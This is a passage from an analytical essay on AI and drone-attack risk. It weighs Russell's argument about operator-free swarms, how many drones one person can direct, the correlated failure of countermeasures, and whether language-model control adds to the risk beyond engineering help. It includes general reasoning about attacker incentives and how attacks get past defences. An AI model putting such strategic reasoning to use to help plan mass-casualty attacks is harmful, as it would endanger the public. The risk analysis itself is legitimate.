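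The logic is easy to write down:

machines in action = the smaller of (machines available) and (people × span of control)

Ten people with 1,000 drones can fly ten at once if each person controls one, or 500 if each controls 50. If the drones need no operators, all 1,000 can fly at once.

Other writers on AI risk argue that if AI supplies weapons expertise and becomes cheaper every year, more groups could afford some kinds of weapons. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and huge factories, which has kept them in the hands of a few states, but other weapons depend more on expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money in the 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, partly because its members lacked the skill. This is a serious argument about engineering help and scientific research, especially in biology, but it has little to do with passing orders to a drone.

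The first objection to Russell's argument is that a small group would struggle to get enough drones. It would have to buy or build them, arm them and store them without anyone noticing, and each step gets harder as the number grows. The objection is much weaker for a state, or for a group that a state supplies. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, so the numbers in Russell's argument are realistic for a country at war.

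Defence is a less reliable reason for reassurance. Drones running the same software share its flaws, so one countermeasure might stop them all. If 1,000 drones each have a 20 per cent chance of getting through and fail independently, about 200 will get through nearly every time. If one countermeasure either stops them all or fails completely, there is an 80 per cent chance that none get through and a 20 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is the same, but the worst case is five times as bad. Defenders would also learn from the first attack, which simple estimates leave out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber models cover defenders' reactions in less detail than attackers' gains.

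People who want to kill many others also have simpler means. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, well over the 50 in the American laws. Many people could do the same but almost none do, so the main limit seems to be how many want to, and a better weapon wouldn't change that number much. But police shot the driver dead at the scene. Someone who could attack from a distance might expect to survive and try again, so drones could attract people who aren't willing to die in an attack.

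### Does language help an attack scale?

Russell's argument depends on removing the operator, whereas a language model that directs existing systems gives an operator another way to issue orders. Stored routes, machine vision and swarm dispatchers already do much of the operator's work. If an attacker has planned everything in advance, one button press starts ten drones or 10,000, so giving the order in words instead adds nothing.

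A translator can increase the number of machines in action only if that number is limited by how many machines one person can direct, and only if people can direct more machines by language than from a menu. No published experiment has shown that they can. Language would be most likely to help with orders that combine several conditions, like the Line Bravo order, but an attack on a crowd or a fixed site doesn't need such orders.

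Reasoning could make a larger difference than translating orders, because a model that replanned well could keep more drones operating than one person can. A model that wrote reliable swarm software could also give an armed group what only companies and states could build before.

An invented example shows how much this distinction matters. If the chance of a drone attack that kills 200 people is 1 per cent a year, the expected toll is two deaths a year. If language direction alone raised that chance to 1.05 per cent, it would add 0.1 expected deaths a year. If engineering help doubled the chance to 2 per cent, it would add two. An attack would be catastrophic in all three cases, but language direction would account for very little of the risk.
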